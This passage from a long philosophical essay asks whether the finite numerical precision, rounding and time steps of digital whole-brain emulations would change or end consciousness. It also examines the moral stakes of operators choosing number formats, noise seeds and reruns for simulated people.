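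This answer raises a problem because it makes consciousness depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Campero and colleagues cite Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. Silencing neurons that were going to stay silent anyway shouldn't make a difference. They also cite Fekete and Edelman, who think that anyone who ties experience to a system's potential must explain how potential could matter. Functionalists don't have an agreed explanation. But the problem concerns unused possibilities, which an analog machine also has, so it gives no particular support to the view that consciousness needs continuous change.

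### Which quantity has to be continuous?

A digital computer is also a physical object whose voltages change continuously. When a stored digit switches from 0 to 1, the voltage in a transistor passes through every value in between. Eliasmith quotes John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, as saying that a digital component spends very little time between its two extreme states. Even so, if consciousness needed only some continuous physical change, every working computer would meet that requirement.

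The brain itself has discrete features. Electric charge comes in indivisible units, although neuroscientists treat the charge on a membrane as continuous. Spikes are all-or-none. Eliasmith concludes that a system is analog or digital only relative to a level of description. Lee mentions that space and time might turn out to be discrete in fundamental physics, in which case nothing, including a brain, would be continuous at the deepest level.

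The objection therefore has to specify a level. The best candidate is the quantity that plays the role of the membrane's voltage, which is a real, smoothly rising voltage in a brain but a pattern of 0s and 1s in the computer. Campero and colleagues describe a related distinction by Maley, who thinks the important feature of analog systems is that the physical quantity grows and shrinks with whatever it represents. A thermometer's column gets longer as the temperature rises, while a digital display only changes its digits. By this criterion, the computer fails however short its time step is, and an analog circuit with a real voltage for each neuron passes.

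We still lack a reason to choose this level. Suppose a surgeon replaced part of someone's brain with a digital chip that did the same information processing. Klatzmann and Doerig use this case against every theory on which biology matters for consciousness but the brain has no special ability to process information. The patient would pass every test and insist nothing had changed, so no experiment could show that their experience had gone. The same objection applies to continuity if it makes no difference to what the brain does. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that such a view might be true, but think science could never support it.

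The strict view faces another difficulty. A brain could be simulated repeatedly, with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, then 0.01, and so on, using more digits each time. The simulated activity would get ever closer to that of a conscious brain, but on the strict view none of the simulations would have any experience, while the continuous system they approach would be fully conscious. Such a sudden change isn't contradictory, but nothing in the behaviour or the neural activity would mark it.

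A defender of continuity can reasonably reply that, however short the steps become, the last simulation in the series is still a collection of digits in a memory chip and is physically no closer to being a brain. But this is an objection to the machine running the simulation, and no longer to the time step.

### Objections to the hardware

This kind of objection follows most directly from integrated information theory, which requires integration among the physical causes inside a system. *Consciousness* (2014) applies the theory to a computer that simulates a brain down to the synapses. It concludes that the simulated brain has no experience, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. The physical computer might have some experience, but it would probably form many small units with very little each, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

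Systems can behave identically and still differ in this respect. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three tiny systems that each count to eight using three on-off units. All three give the same output for every input and go through equivalent sequences of states. Two of them each form an integrated whole, one with a richer structure than the other, while the third splits into two separate parts. According to the theory, they would differ in consciousness too.

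Someone who accepts the theory would expect a digital simulation to lack human consciousness even if numerical error were zero. Halving the time step makes the same circuits go through twice as many cycles, but it doesn't change their connections. The theory also doesn't imply that consciousness needs continuous change. The Transmitter's essay notes that the theory's mathematics is defined only for discrete systems, and counts this as a flaw because brains change continuously.

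Global workspace theory can also lead to this conclusion, depending on how it is read. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two readings. On the first, consciousness needs the right algorithm, in which information wins a competition and becomes available throughout the system; on the second, it needs physical parts that really compete and affect one another at the same moment. A conventional computer might satisfy the first reading but fail the second, because its processor fetches numbers from a separate memory on a fixed schedule. Chandaria and colleagues think it could still satisfy the second if its larger modules depended on one another so closely that a change to any of them spread through the whole system.

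Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, distinguishes two versions of the requirement that parts act together. In the first, which he calls Chord, the physical ingredients of an experience have to be present at the same instant, like the notes of a chord. Hardware that does strictly one thing at a time could then never support an experience with two or more such ingredients. In the second, Arpeggio, the ingredients only have to occur within the same short window, like the notes of a melody. A sequential computer could meet this requirement if it finished the relevant updates within that window, but calculating with more digits wouldn't help it meet either version.

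The hardware that best meets such requirements may not be the most accurate. Chandaria and colleagues expect physical integration to be more likely in neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a nervous system and keep memory and processing together. The Loihi 2 chips that ran Wang and colleagues' fly brain are neuromorphic, but they stored the brain's connections less accurately than the original software, which can run on an ordinary processor. Someone who thinks physical causal structure matters could without contradiction consider the less accurate of the two simulations the better candidate for consciousness.

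## Is an error harmless if it is smaller than the brain's own noise?

A living brain never follows one fixed trajectory, because its synapses fail by chance and its ion channels open and close at random. The person stays conscious anyway. This suggests a general reply to worries about rounding and time steps:

1. Brains stay conscious through constant random disturbance.
2. A programmer can make numerical error smaller than that disturbance.
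3. Numerical error therefore doesn't remove consciousness.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a numerical error does no more damage than a random disturbance of at least the same size. Someone who thinks experience requires continuous change would reject this premise, because a noisy voltage still changes continuously. Functionalists have reason to check it too, because two errors of equal size can have very different effects.

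SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares the situation to digital music. Converting a recording into numbers can lose something, but an analog player doesn't produce exactly the same sound twice. The conversion is good enough if its distortion is smaller than the variation between playings.

### From Turing to brain emulation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine (one that jumps between separate states), and that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron could make a large difference to the impulse the neuron sends out. His reply relied on the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to identify a hidden machine from its typed answers.

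Turing imagined a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. If the interrogator asks for the value of π, the computer can't predict the analyser's exact answer, but it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

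These answers have a standard deviation of about 0.009, so an error in the computer's tenth decimal place would be undetectable. But the computer has to choose its answers at random. If it always answered 3.14, it would be more accurate than the analyser but easier to catch, because the interrogator could repeat the question and see that the answer never changed.

Turing's reply concerns what an interrogator could detect, not whether either machine has experiences. According to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, he had already written in a 1948 report that brains are probably continuous machines but "very similar to much discrete machinery".

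The philosopher David Chalmers extended the argument from behaviour to the mind in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (1993). He considered the objection that thinking might depend on analog values or chaos, which a discrete model can't reproduce exactly. He replied that a discrete model can be as accurate as anyone likes. Chaos may amplify the remaining difference, but he found it implausible that mental processes depend on the tenth decimal place of an analog quantity, since background noise would swamp it. The simulation might not do what the person did on a particular occasion, but it would do something they might have done "had background noise been a little different".

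This covers thought and behaviour. For experience, Chalmers used a thought experiment in which a surgeon installs a silicon circuit beside one of a person's neural circuits, with the same pattern of causes and effects, and adds a switch to change which one is in use. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch might turn the person's red experiences blue. But they could never notice, because they would go on to think and say all the same things. Chalmers considered this absurd and concluded that experience depends only on the pattern of causes and effects.

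A digital approximation doesn't have exactly the same pattern as the neural circuit, so flipping the switch would change some later spikes. The noise comparison is meant to address this problem, since the circuit's own noise would have changed spikes anyway.

Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection to a similar case, in which silicon parts replace neurons one by one. Block thinks the argument from this case begs the question, because if experience depends on what the brain is made of, replacing the neurons changes the experience. He also argues that people can undergo a change in experience without noticing.

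Sandberg and Bostrom turned the noise comparison into a criterion for emulation. Their strict definition requires a simulation's state to stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's, which no simulation of a chaotic brain could do for long. They therefore suggested a softer definition, which only requires the model's error to stay below the noise level. Such a simulation would be "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". They left consciousness out of their analysis, so applying the criterion to consciousness also requires an argument like Chalmers's switch.

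Requiring only that the simulated activity be possible is too weak a test, because almost any pattern of activity is possible in a noisy brain. For example, 1,000 synapses that each independently release transmitter 30% of the time could all fail together, with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵⁵. A simulation in which this happened every minute would be wrong. The criterion has to compare how often things happen across many runs.

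### How many digits are enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the precision of a number stored with M binary digits. Its signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels

where the "noise" is the rounding error. They assume that the errors spread evenly across the gaps between storable values. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten, so each extra digit doubles the ratio and adds about 6 decibels. Sixteen digits give 96 decibels and 32 give 193.

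A neuron's voltage normally stays within a range of about 150 millivolts. This is about 23,000 times the thermal noise in the 100-picofarad cell described earlier, so 15 bits, with evenly spaced voltage levels, would put the rounding error below that noise. Seven bits would put it below the fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts that London and colleagues calculated for rat cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought it relatively easy to keep the error below the brain's natural noise, except in isolated parts of a system and in processes too fast for heat to disturb.

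The formula describes a number that the computer stores once, but a simulation rounds each voltage ten thousand times per second. In a leaky neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 99.5% of any earlier error survives each step. Independent errors that average zero build up to about 10 times the typical size of one error. A constant bias builds up to 200 times its size, so a bias of 3 microvolts per step, which is less than half the thermal noise, would eventually shift the voltage by 0.6 millivolts.

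A fair test compares the accumulated error with the accumulated noise. The thermal noise of 6.5 microvolts builds up from many smaller disturbances of about 0.65 microvolts per step. With stochastic rounding, 32-bit numbers still pass easily, because their accumulated error near −60 millivolts is at most about 20 nanovolts. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, the error can reach about 0.15 millivolts, which is more than 20 times the thermal noise but only about a fourteenth of London's lower estimate. Whether 16-bit numbers pass therefore depends on which noise the programmer chooses for comparison.

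### Small errors that don't behave like noise

Unlike noise, a biased error can in effect change a neuron's properties, so it makes sense to compare it with other changes of that kind. With 0.1-millisecond steps, forward Euler gives exactly the voltages that the original equation would give if the neuron's time constant were 19.95 milliseconds instead of 20. That 0.25% change looks minor compared with the effect of a fever. Ion channels open and close roughly 10% faster for each degree of warming, and people usually stay conscious through a mild fever. But a small bias can still determine whether a neuron fires, as in the neuron that stalled just below its threshold.

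Errors can also be correlated across cells. Suppose noise moves the voltages of 10,000 neurons independently, with a standard deviation of 3 millivolts. The fluctuations mostly cancel, so the average voltage has a standard deviation of only 0.03 millivolts. If a rounding rule raises every voltage by 0.1 millivolts, the error is a thirtieth of the noise in each cell but more than three times the noise in the average. The artificial synchrony caused by coarse time steps is a correlated error in timing. Real neurons' fluctuations are partly correlated, so their average would be noisier than in this example and a shared error would stand out less.

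Some parts of the brain have so little noise that rounding errors can exceed it. Eliasmith cites measurements showing that axons with an insulating sheath add only a few microseconds of jitter over 10 centimetres, while rounding a spike's arrival to the nearest 0.1 millisecond can move it by up to 50 microseconds. This error usually matters less than the comparison suggests, because the synapse at the end of the axon is much noisier. Eliasmith also cites evidence that neurons' coding efficiency peaks at a resolution of 0.4 milliseconds and falls at finer ones. A model of the circuits that locate sounds would need more precise spike times, because people can use differences of about 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear.

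The comparison is also weaker for a simulation that leaves out noise. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman had argued that most chaotic systems collapse into repetitive or constant activity when a computer makes them discrete. Eliasmith (2002) replied that Freeman's analysis assumes there is no noise, and that Freeman found the problem less severe when noise is present. Simulated noise can therefore protect a network from some effects of rounding. A simulation without noise lacks this protection, so its rounding error could matter even if it is smaller than the noise in a living brain.

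A programmer can measure and reduce all of these defects:

| Defect | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average the difference from a more precise calculation over many steps | Exact integration where the equations allow it, stochastic rounding, more digits |
| Correlation across cells | Compare errors in pairs of neurons and in population averages | Independent random rounding for each neuron, interpolated spike times |
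| Error where the brain is precise | Compare spike-time errors with the jitter recorded in that pathway | Shorter steps or exact spike times in that pathway |
| Missing noise | Compare the variability of repeated runs with recordings | Noise with the right size, timing and correlations |

The first two measurements need only a more accurate simulation. The last two need good recordings of the brain's own noise, which are harder to get. Recorded variability may include signals that nobody has recognised yet, which would make the noise look larger than it is and the limit on numerical error too high.

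### From a small error to a small change in experience

The noise comparison assumes that a slightly inaccurate simulation has nearly the same conscious properties as the brain. Kanai and Ma (2026) state this assumption mathematically in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. On their view, consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, which includes its possible states, how they follow one another, and how its internal parts would respond if someone interfered with them. Kanai and Ma don't require a simulation to match the brain exactly, because brains are noisy and always changing.

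Let d_K be the distance between the causal organisation of a brain and that of a machine, and d_Q the distance between their conscious properties. The stability assumption is that

d_Q ≤ L × d_K

for some fixed number L. If the two systems' causal organisation differs by less than ε, their conscious properties differ by less than Lε. With L = 5, for example, a difference of 0.01 in organisation could change experience by at most 0.05, on whatever scale someone has chosen for experience.

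As Kanai and Ma acknowledge, this result follows immediately from the assumption, so the argument is only as strong as that assumption. Nobody knows the value of L. If it were 1,000, the same difference of 0.01 could change experience by up to 10, and on many scales a limit that large would rule out nothing.

The assumption also conflicts with all-or-nothing consciousness. If a conscious system scores 1 and an unconscious one scores 0, any two systems whose organisation differs by less than 1/L must have the same score. A series of brains could run from a waking one to a comatose one, each differing from the next by less than 1/L. They would all have the same score, so if the waking brain were conscious, the comatose one would be too. To avoid this result, one must accept that consciousness fades by degrees or that the assumption fails somewhere in the series. If it fails only near the boundary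 between conscious and unconscious brains, small errors could still be harmless in a simulation of a normal waking brain, provided that waking brains are far enough from that boundary.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure distance. Kanai and Ma suggest that the measure could include the probabilities of moving between states, responses to interference, and the shape of the attractors, but they don't specify a formula. If it included exact spike times, two runs of the same brain could be far apart. They add that if consciousness depends on precise continuous dynamics, the measure has to include the relevant continuous variables. A digital simulation might then be far from the brain however short its steps are. Someone who thinks consciousness requires continuous change could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that the simulation is conscious.

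There is also a technical gap, because Kanai and Ma work out their definitions only for deterministic systems with discrete time and a finite number of states. They say that continuous time and genuine randomness raise further questions, and they leave open which level of detail matters for consciousness. Comparing a noisy, continuous brain with its digital simulation requires answers to all of these questions.

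The brain's tolerance of noise gives the assumption some support, but noise mostly disturbs the brain's state, and the assumption is about its organisation. Small lasting changes, such as the loss of a few neurons, are better evidence because people generally undergo them without any obvious change in experience.

A large, repeatable change in experience after a tiny change in organisation would count against the assumption. Researchers could look for one by raising the dose of an anaesthetic in smaller and smaller steps around the point where a patient loses consciousness. If the whole change in experience always occurred within a single step, however small, no fixed L could be large enough. Real steps can't be made arbitrarily small, so an experiment could only show that L is at least some large number. The researchers would also have to choose the measure of distance beforehand, or a defender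 of the assumption could always reply that the measure had missed an important difference.

### Does the brain have a level below which detail stops mattering?

An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the behaviour of steel beams doesn't depend on the details of individual particles. Physicists call this a separation of scales. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light can be modelled accurately without following each atom. Turbulence is a counterexample, because predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow too. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a suitable cut-off above the level of atoms, and accepted that emulation would be infeasible if it doesn't. They also mentioned as a warning sign that stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision.

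Seth doubts that the brain has a clean cut-off. Engineers design computers so that software doesn't depend on the details of the hardware, but brains evolved without that aim, and their functions have come to depend in many ways on the cells that carry them out. For example, nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes. Some spikes also appear to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, which ties signalling to metabolism. Milinkovic and Aru make a similar claim, which they call scale inseparability. SelfAwarePatterns agrees that there was no evolutionary reason for neat layers, since engineers use them to make designs easier to understand and maintain.

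This is the most serious objection to the noise comparison, because a tiny detail could matter a great deal if other processes depended on it. But most of the examples concern model error. A simulation without nitric oxide would be wrong even if it were computed with infinite precision. If the programmer includes nitric oxide, they must still choose how finely to divide the space it diffuses through. Seth, following the philosopher Rosa Cao, says that silicon neurons would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a relatively coarse grid to be enough, because the molecule spreads so quickly and widely.

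When applied to rounding, the objection requires that voltage differences far smaller than thermal noise have systematic effects. That is hard to believe, because heat constantly scrambles such differences in the living brain.

Seth describes two measures that could help to settle the matter. A coarse description of a system has informational closure if finer detail wouldn't improve predictions of its coarse future. If Y is the coarse state and X the fine one, this means that

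I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | Yₜ) = 0

where I is the information, in bits, that the fine state adds to a prediction already based on the coarse one. Causal closure is the equivalent for interventions. An experimenter who sets the coarse state has then done everything possible to determine the coarse outcome, and changing the finer details as well makes no difference.

To test a simulated brain for causal closure, a programmer could take one state stored in 32-bit numbers, create many 64-bit versions that all round to it, and run each version with many different noise seeds. If firing rates, rhythms and responses to input had the same distribution for every version, the extra digits would have no systematic effect on them. The exact spikes would probably still differ between versions run with the same seed, because a chaotic network amplifies small differences. This test changes only the starting state,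 so a convergence test would still have to check the effect of rounding at every step.

A lack of closure would not always be a problem in a living brain. If a synapse releases transmitter 30% of the time, each outcome carries about 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the position of every calcium ion and vesicle might remove most of that uncertainty, in which case the coarse description isn't closed. But a random number can stand in for those positions unless they carry a hidden signal, like hunger in the earlier example. Researchers therefore need to find out whether the detail changes the relationships between coarse events, not just whether it helps predict those events.

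### Who has to show that the difference matters?

Klatzmann and Doerig accept, for the sake of argument, that brains can do things that digital computers can't. They then ask for evidence that these abilities matter for consciousness.

The comparison between brains and weather models shows that finite precision can preserve the large-scale behaviour of a chaotic system, but it doesn't show that consciousness would be preserved too. Climate models also don't rely only on keeping numerical errors small. They can't resolve small eddies, so scientists add approximate formulas for the eddies' average effects and check the results against observations. A programmer could similarly check a simulated brain against recordings of neural activity, but nobody has an independent measurement of experience to use for such a check.

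Klatzmann and Doerig think that anyone who says only living systems can be conscious has to show that some feature is both unique to biology and important for consciousness. Experiments have linked consciousness to how neurons combine signals in their dendrites, for example, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Anyone who makes this claim should also predict that consciousness is present when, and only when, the feature is present. Global workspace theory, for instance, predicts that people see a faint target when it triggers ignition and miss it when it doesn't.

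Brain implants could eventually allow a similar test of numerical error. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex with electrodes. If a future implant took over more of the brain's processing, researchers could change its time step or number of digits without telling the patient, and ask whether anything looked different. A reliable difference in the patient's answers would show that precision affects experience, or at least reports of it. If the patient reported no difference, a critic could still say that the experience had changed.

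Klatzmann and Doerig would answer, as they did about the digital chip, that no evidence could support such a claim, because all tests of consciousness rely on behaviour and reports. But a simulated person's report of being conscious can't settle the question either, because an accurate simulation would give that report whether or not it had experiences.

Kanai and Ma allow that two systems with the same behaviour and reports could differ in experience if their internal organisation differed, but they ask the critic to identify the missing organisation. A critic of numerical approximation could point to a bias, a shared error or missing noise, which a programmer could then correct. If the critic objects instead that the stored values change in jumps at all, neither reducing the error nor comparing it with noise will answer the objection.

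## Do small numerical deviations matter morally?

Anyone who runs a simulated brain has to choose a time step and a number format, probably long before philosophers agree on whether the result is conscious. Suppose an operator switches a simulated person from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers to save money. The resulting deviations could matter morally in four ways:

- They could end the person's consciousness.
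- They could leave the person conscious but make the experience worse.
- They could change which life the person lives, without making a good life any more or less likely.
- They could change how many experiences there are.

### Two ways to be wrong about consciousness

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. If we mistakenly deny moral status to a simulated person who has experiences, the operator might delete them or leave them in pain with little thought. Mistakenly granting it to a program that has no experiences could divert money and protection from living people. This second mistake would also hide a death if low precision had ended a scanned person's consciousness, because the family would keep visiting and nobody would see a reason to restore the precision.

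*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* explains why it is hard to rule out either mistake. We don't know which things are conscious, whether consciousness comes in degrees, or how to test for it. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of assuming the most for acting under this uncertainty, and applied it to virtual animals. Under this principle, researchers assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If a laboratory needs permission to pinch a real mouse's tail, it also needs permission to pinch an emulated mouse's tail.

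Under the principle, a person running on 16-bit numbers would get the same protection as one running on 64-bit numbers. But the principle is little help in deciding whether to switch formats, because it assumes the person could have full mental properties both before and after the switch.

BioEdge quotes Sandberg's example of an emulation with a severe mental illness. If doctors are not allowed to let a living patient in the same condition die, the operator is not allowed to switch off the emulation either. Researchers could end up maintaining many such "patients" at great cost, with no realistic hope of curing them.

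Numerical faults might produce more of these patients, but they should be easier to treat than most virtual illnesses because the operator can restore the missing digits. But any synapses that changed during the fault would stay changed. The operator could return to an earlier backup, though the person would lose all memories formed since. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls such a loss a partial death and suggests it doesn't seem as bad as ordinary death.

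### Distress that behaviour doesn't show

A biased error could make someone's life worse without making them unconscious. For example, rounding connection strengths to coarse values can strengthen excitation without strengthening inhibition. If inhibition was barely keeping a network under control, this could cause seizure-like bursts. In living patients, a seizure confined to one part of the brain can cause sudden fear or nausea while the person sits quietly. A simulated person might feel the same while completing their work, and an operator who checked only the work would see nothing wrong.

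Even if the operator notices a change, they might mistake its cause. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect uploading itself to change people's personalities, needs and goals. A low mood caused by a rounding rule could therefore look like a natural reaction to losing one's body.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises a more general warning from several philosophers that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and that researchers who can't tell which systems are conscious wouldn't know to stop it. Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness for this reason, while John Basl prefers milder precautions. A biased rounding rule fits the warning because everyone running on the same software would have the same fault.

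Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, suggest looking for suffering in a digital mind's internal activity, because the mind can fake the outward signs, including its own reports. A computer can measure this activity precisely and constantly. They compare this to medicine, where a reflex in response to painful stimuli has proved a reliable measure of pain. An operator could use this approach to compare activity in the simulated pain pathways between number formats.

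Such a measure needs to be checked against other evidence. Doctors can compare a reflex with what patients say they feel, but in a simulation, a numerical fault might change how activity in a pain pathway affects the rest of the brain, so that the usual match between reflex and report no longer holds. Unusual activity would still be a good reason to rerun the same moment at higher precision and see whether the activity disappears.

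### A happy decade and a sad one

Suppose an operator simulates the same woman twice in a simulated town, with the same seed, except that the computer rounds one voltage up in the first run and down in the second. Her neurons' spikes diverge, probably within a second. A week later, in the first run, she stays to talk after a concert, joins a choir and is happy for the next ten years. In the second run she leaves early, takes a job in another town and is lonely for most of the decade. If a happy year scores 8 out of 10 and a lonely one scores 3, the first decade is worth 80 points and the second 30.

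In one sense the rounding cost her 50 points, since she would have joined the choir if the voltage had gone the other way. But nobody could have known this beforehand. Suppose a happy decade has a 60% chance whichever way the computer rounds. The expected score is then

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60

in both cases, so the expected harm of rounding down is zero. The loneliness is still bad, and the operator should still help her if she asks. It just gives no reason to prefer one rounding direction over the other.

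Ordinary lives are just as sensitive to trivial events. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, you delay them by half a minute, which may change whom they meet that day and eventually whom they marry. It could also change which children they have, because a small difference in timing can lead a different sperm to fertilise the egg. Some of these changes will turn out badly, but we don't think asking for directions is reckless, because the delay is just as likely to prevent a misfortune as to cause one.

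This reasoning fails if the error is biased. Suppose a lower-precision number format slightly disturbs the regulation of mood and lowers the chance of a happy decade from 60% to 59%. Each person's expected loss is small, but among a million simulated people there would be about 10,000 extra sad decades. The operator could not identify the victims, because anyone who had a sad decade might have had one without the error.

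The bias would also be hard to detect by comparing lives. To tell 59% from 60% with reasonable confidence, an operator would need roughly 19,000 simulated decades in each format, and more than 15,000 of the decades across the two formats would be sad. Looking for the bias in firing patterns over short runs would be much better.

Shores worries that divergence could make the emulation a different person, and compares the brain to a slot machine, whose most important property is unpredictability. An exact copy of the machine would reveal the original's next result, so a copy could only stay unpredictable by producing different results. But people also change from year to year without becoming someone else. Even without noise, an emulation would diverge from the original as soon as the two had different experiences. Most people who want to be emulated would presumably welcome this, because an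 emulation that never diverged would have to die when the original did.

### An operator who chooses the seed

Picking a seed is no worse than tossing a coin unless the operator knows how the run turns out. Suppose the operator runs the woman's next decade with ten different seeds, looks at the results, and keeps one. At least one decade will almost certainly be happy, since the chance that all ten are sad is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. An operator who sees a happy decade and keeps a sad one, perhaps because it makes a better story, has chosen her loneliness.

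Choosing the happiest decade has a moral downside too. On average, four of the ten would be sad, and if simulated people are conscious, someone has already lived through each of those. The operator then deletes nine people, or at least nine versions of one person, each with ten years of memories that the others lack.

A forecast that took less computation would avoid this, but it couldn't reliably identify which seed leads to the choir. In a chaotic brain, the forecast would have to reproduce almost every spike until the two lives separated, which would amount to running the simulation. A rough model might still predict that most versions of the woman would be happier in a choir, and the operator could then simply suggest that she join one.

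Chomanski quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare someone running a simulated world to a god. They think the power to "change the past by going back to a save point" brings a god's obligations. The definition of vulnerability Chomanski uses closely fits the choice of seeds. A person is extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it from only one other party, who is free to withhold it. Simulated adults might remain this vulnerable for their whole lives.

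Chomanski sees this mainly as a problem for institutions and prefers many competing ones to a single central authority. A simulated person who distrusted one operator could then move to another. Linssen and Koene point out that moving might be difficult if the brain model depended on one operator's specialised chips. The new computer would also round differently and so change the course of the person's life, but that would be a reason to stay only if its errors were biased.

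### Does an exact rerun create new experience?

Suppose the operator runs the happy decade again with the same starting state, seed, simulated town and order of arithmetic, so that every spike repeats exactly. Has the woman had ten happy years or twenty?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks a similar question about two brains in identical states and names the two possible answers. Under Duplication, there are two streams of experience, even though nobody could tell them apart from the inside. Under Unification, there is only one. The same answers apply to reruns, because Unification holds whether the matching brain exists now or existed long ago. The rerun therefore adds a second happy decade under Duplication and no experience under Unification.

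Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. Under Unification, an operator could copy a brain in severe pain without creating any more pain, which is hard to believe. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely. Every possible human brain state would then occur somewhere by chance, so under Unification nothing we did could add any pain or pleasure to the world.

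He also argues that Unification would undermine science. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a measured temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would measure 3.1 by chance. We can trust our result because far more observers see the true value than a false one. But if identical experiences counted only once, seeing 3.1 would be no rarer than seeing 2.7, and we would learn nothing from the measurement.

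Bruno (2008), in a mailing list reply, called the ethical argument wishful thinking. The objection has some force, since a view can have terrible implications and still be true. It is weaker against the argument about measurement, because anyone who rejects that argument needs another explanation of how observations can be evidence in an infinite universe.

Suppose the rerun differs from the first run in one digit of one voltage. Under Duplication, there are two streams of experience with or without the difference. Under Unification, the number of streams depends on what has to match for the runs to share one. If the stored numbers must be identical, an operator could create a second stream by changing one digit, even when the change is too small for the woman to notice. If only the experiences must be identical, the runs share one stream until the woman sees, feels or thinks something different.

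In a chaotic brain, a small numerical difference would probably soon change the experience. Even if the two runs shared their first minute of experience, the rest of the decade would be new. On both views, the rerun would then have created almost ten years of additional experience. Someone who replayed a painful decade could use Unification as an excuse only if the runs matched digit for digit or the difference soon disappeared, for example because the computer rounded it away.

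The number of experiences doesn't settle how much each one matters. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes that emulations are conscious and discusses how much ethical weight several copies of one brain should have, connecting this to the value people place on diversity. Someone who values diversity for its own sake might think a second identical happy decade adds less than a different happy decade, but it would be much harder to say the same about a second identical decade of pain.

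Counting experiences also matters for computers that do every calculation twice to catch hardware faults. Bostrom considers a computer in which every basic component is paired with a duplicate, and each pair's outputs merge before the next step. He thinks there is only one stream of experience, because neither half can carry out a different computation by itself. In his view, a second stream appears once a doubled section is large enough, and runs separately for long enough, that it would have been conscious alone. A data centre running two copies of a simulated person would therefore have one stream of experience if it compared them after every operation, and two if it compared them once a day. Bostrom also argues that some systems with unreliable parts could contain a fractional number of experiences.

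Being able to repeat a run exactly also complicates Aaronson's objection to deleting the last copy of an emulation. Suppose the operator deletes the woman at the end of her decade but keeps the starting state, the seed and the simulated town. The computer could recreate her exactly, so it is unclear whether the last copy is gone. But under Duplication, someone would have to live through the whole decade again to recreate her.

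### Lowering precision to save money

Coarser approximations could greatly reduce the memory and computation a simulation needs. Storing one 64-bit number for each of a human brain's 100 trillion synapses takes 800 terabytes, while 16-bit numbers would take 200. Doubling the time step roughly halves the computation.

Coarser approximation can also benefit the simulated person. If a computer can only just run someone in real time, halving the time step would make them live at half speed, and a ten-minute phone call with a living friend would take twenty minutes. In a talk covered by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society. Some people might reasonably accept a little more numerical error to live in real time.

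Linssen and Koene propose a way to make such decisions. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the original person, and they want a standard set of tests to measure it. Some tests would compare neural activity, and others would cover memory, language, planning, movement and social skills. A higher score is not always better, because an accurate emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

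They admit that nobody knows in advance which improvements are worth paying for, such as more digits or more compartments per neuron. They also consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Their proposal doesn't give an order for the tests, but it makes sense to start with those that put the fewest possible people at risk:

1. Test single neurons and small circuits in both formats, using recorded input, and look for biased errors. These are very unlikely to be conscious by themselves.
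2. Run the whole brain briefly from saved states with many seeds, and do the convergence test described earlier.
3. In the same short runs, look for seizure-like bursts and for changes in the pathways involved in pain and fear.
4. With the person's consent, repeat the psychological tests without revealing which format is running. In one memory test, people watch a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one shown, say, three steps earlier. Questions about the person's own past are also important, since rounding could erase weak memories.
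5. Repeat all of this after months of use.

From the second step onwards, each test may involve someone conscious. Under the principle of assuming the most, the operator would have to treat even a ten-second test run as involving a person who might be suffering. Short runs limit the possible harm but can't reveal slow drift, so it would be safer to keep a high-precision version of the software ready and switch back to it at the first sign of trouble.

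Linssen and Koene also want the law to protect simulated people. Operators could be liable if running someone at low fidelity for too long damaged that person's brain model. Cheap emulations might make people prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature, and those who couldn't afford a better emulation would have to live with them. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest that a minimum fidelity could become something like a human right.

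A fixed number of bits would be a poor legal minimum. A 24-bit requirement would have allowed both 24-bit formats tested on the fly-brain chip, including the one that suppressed most of the spikes.
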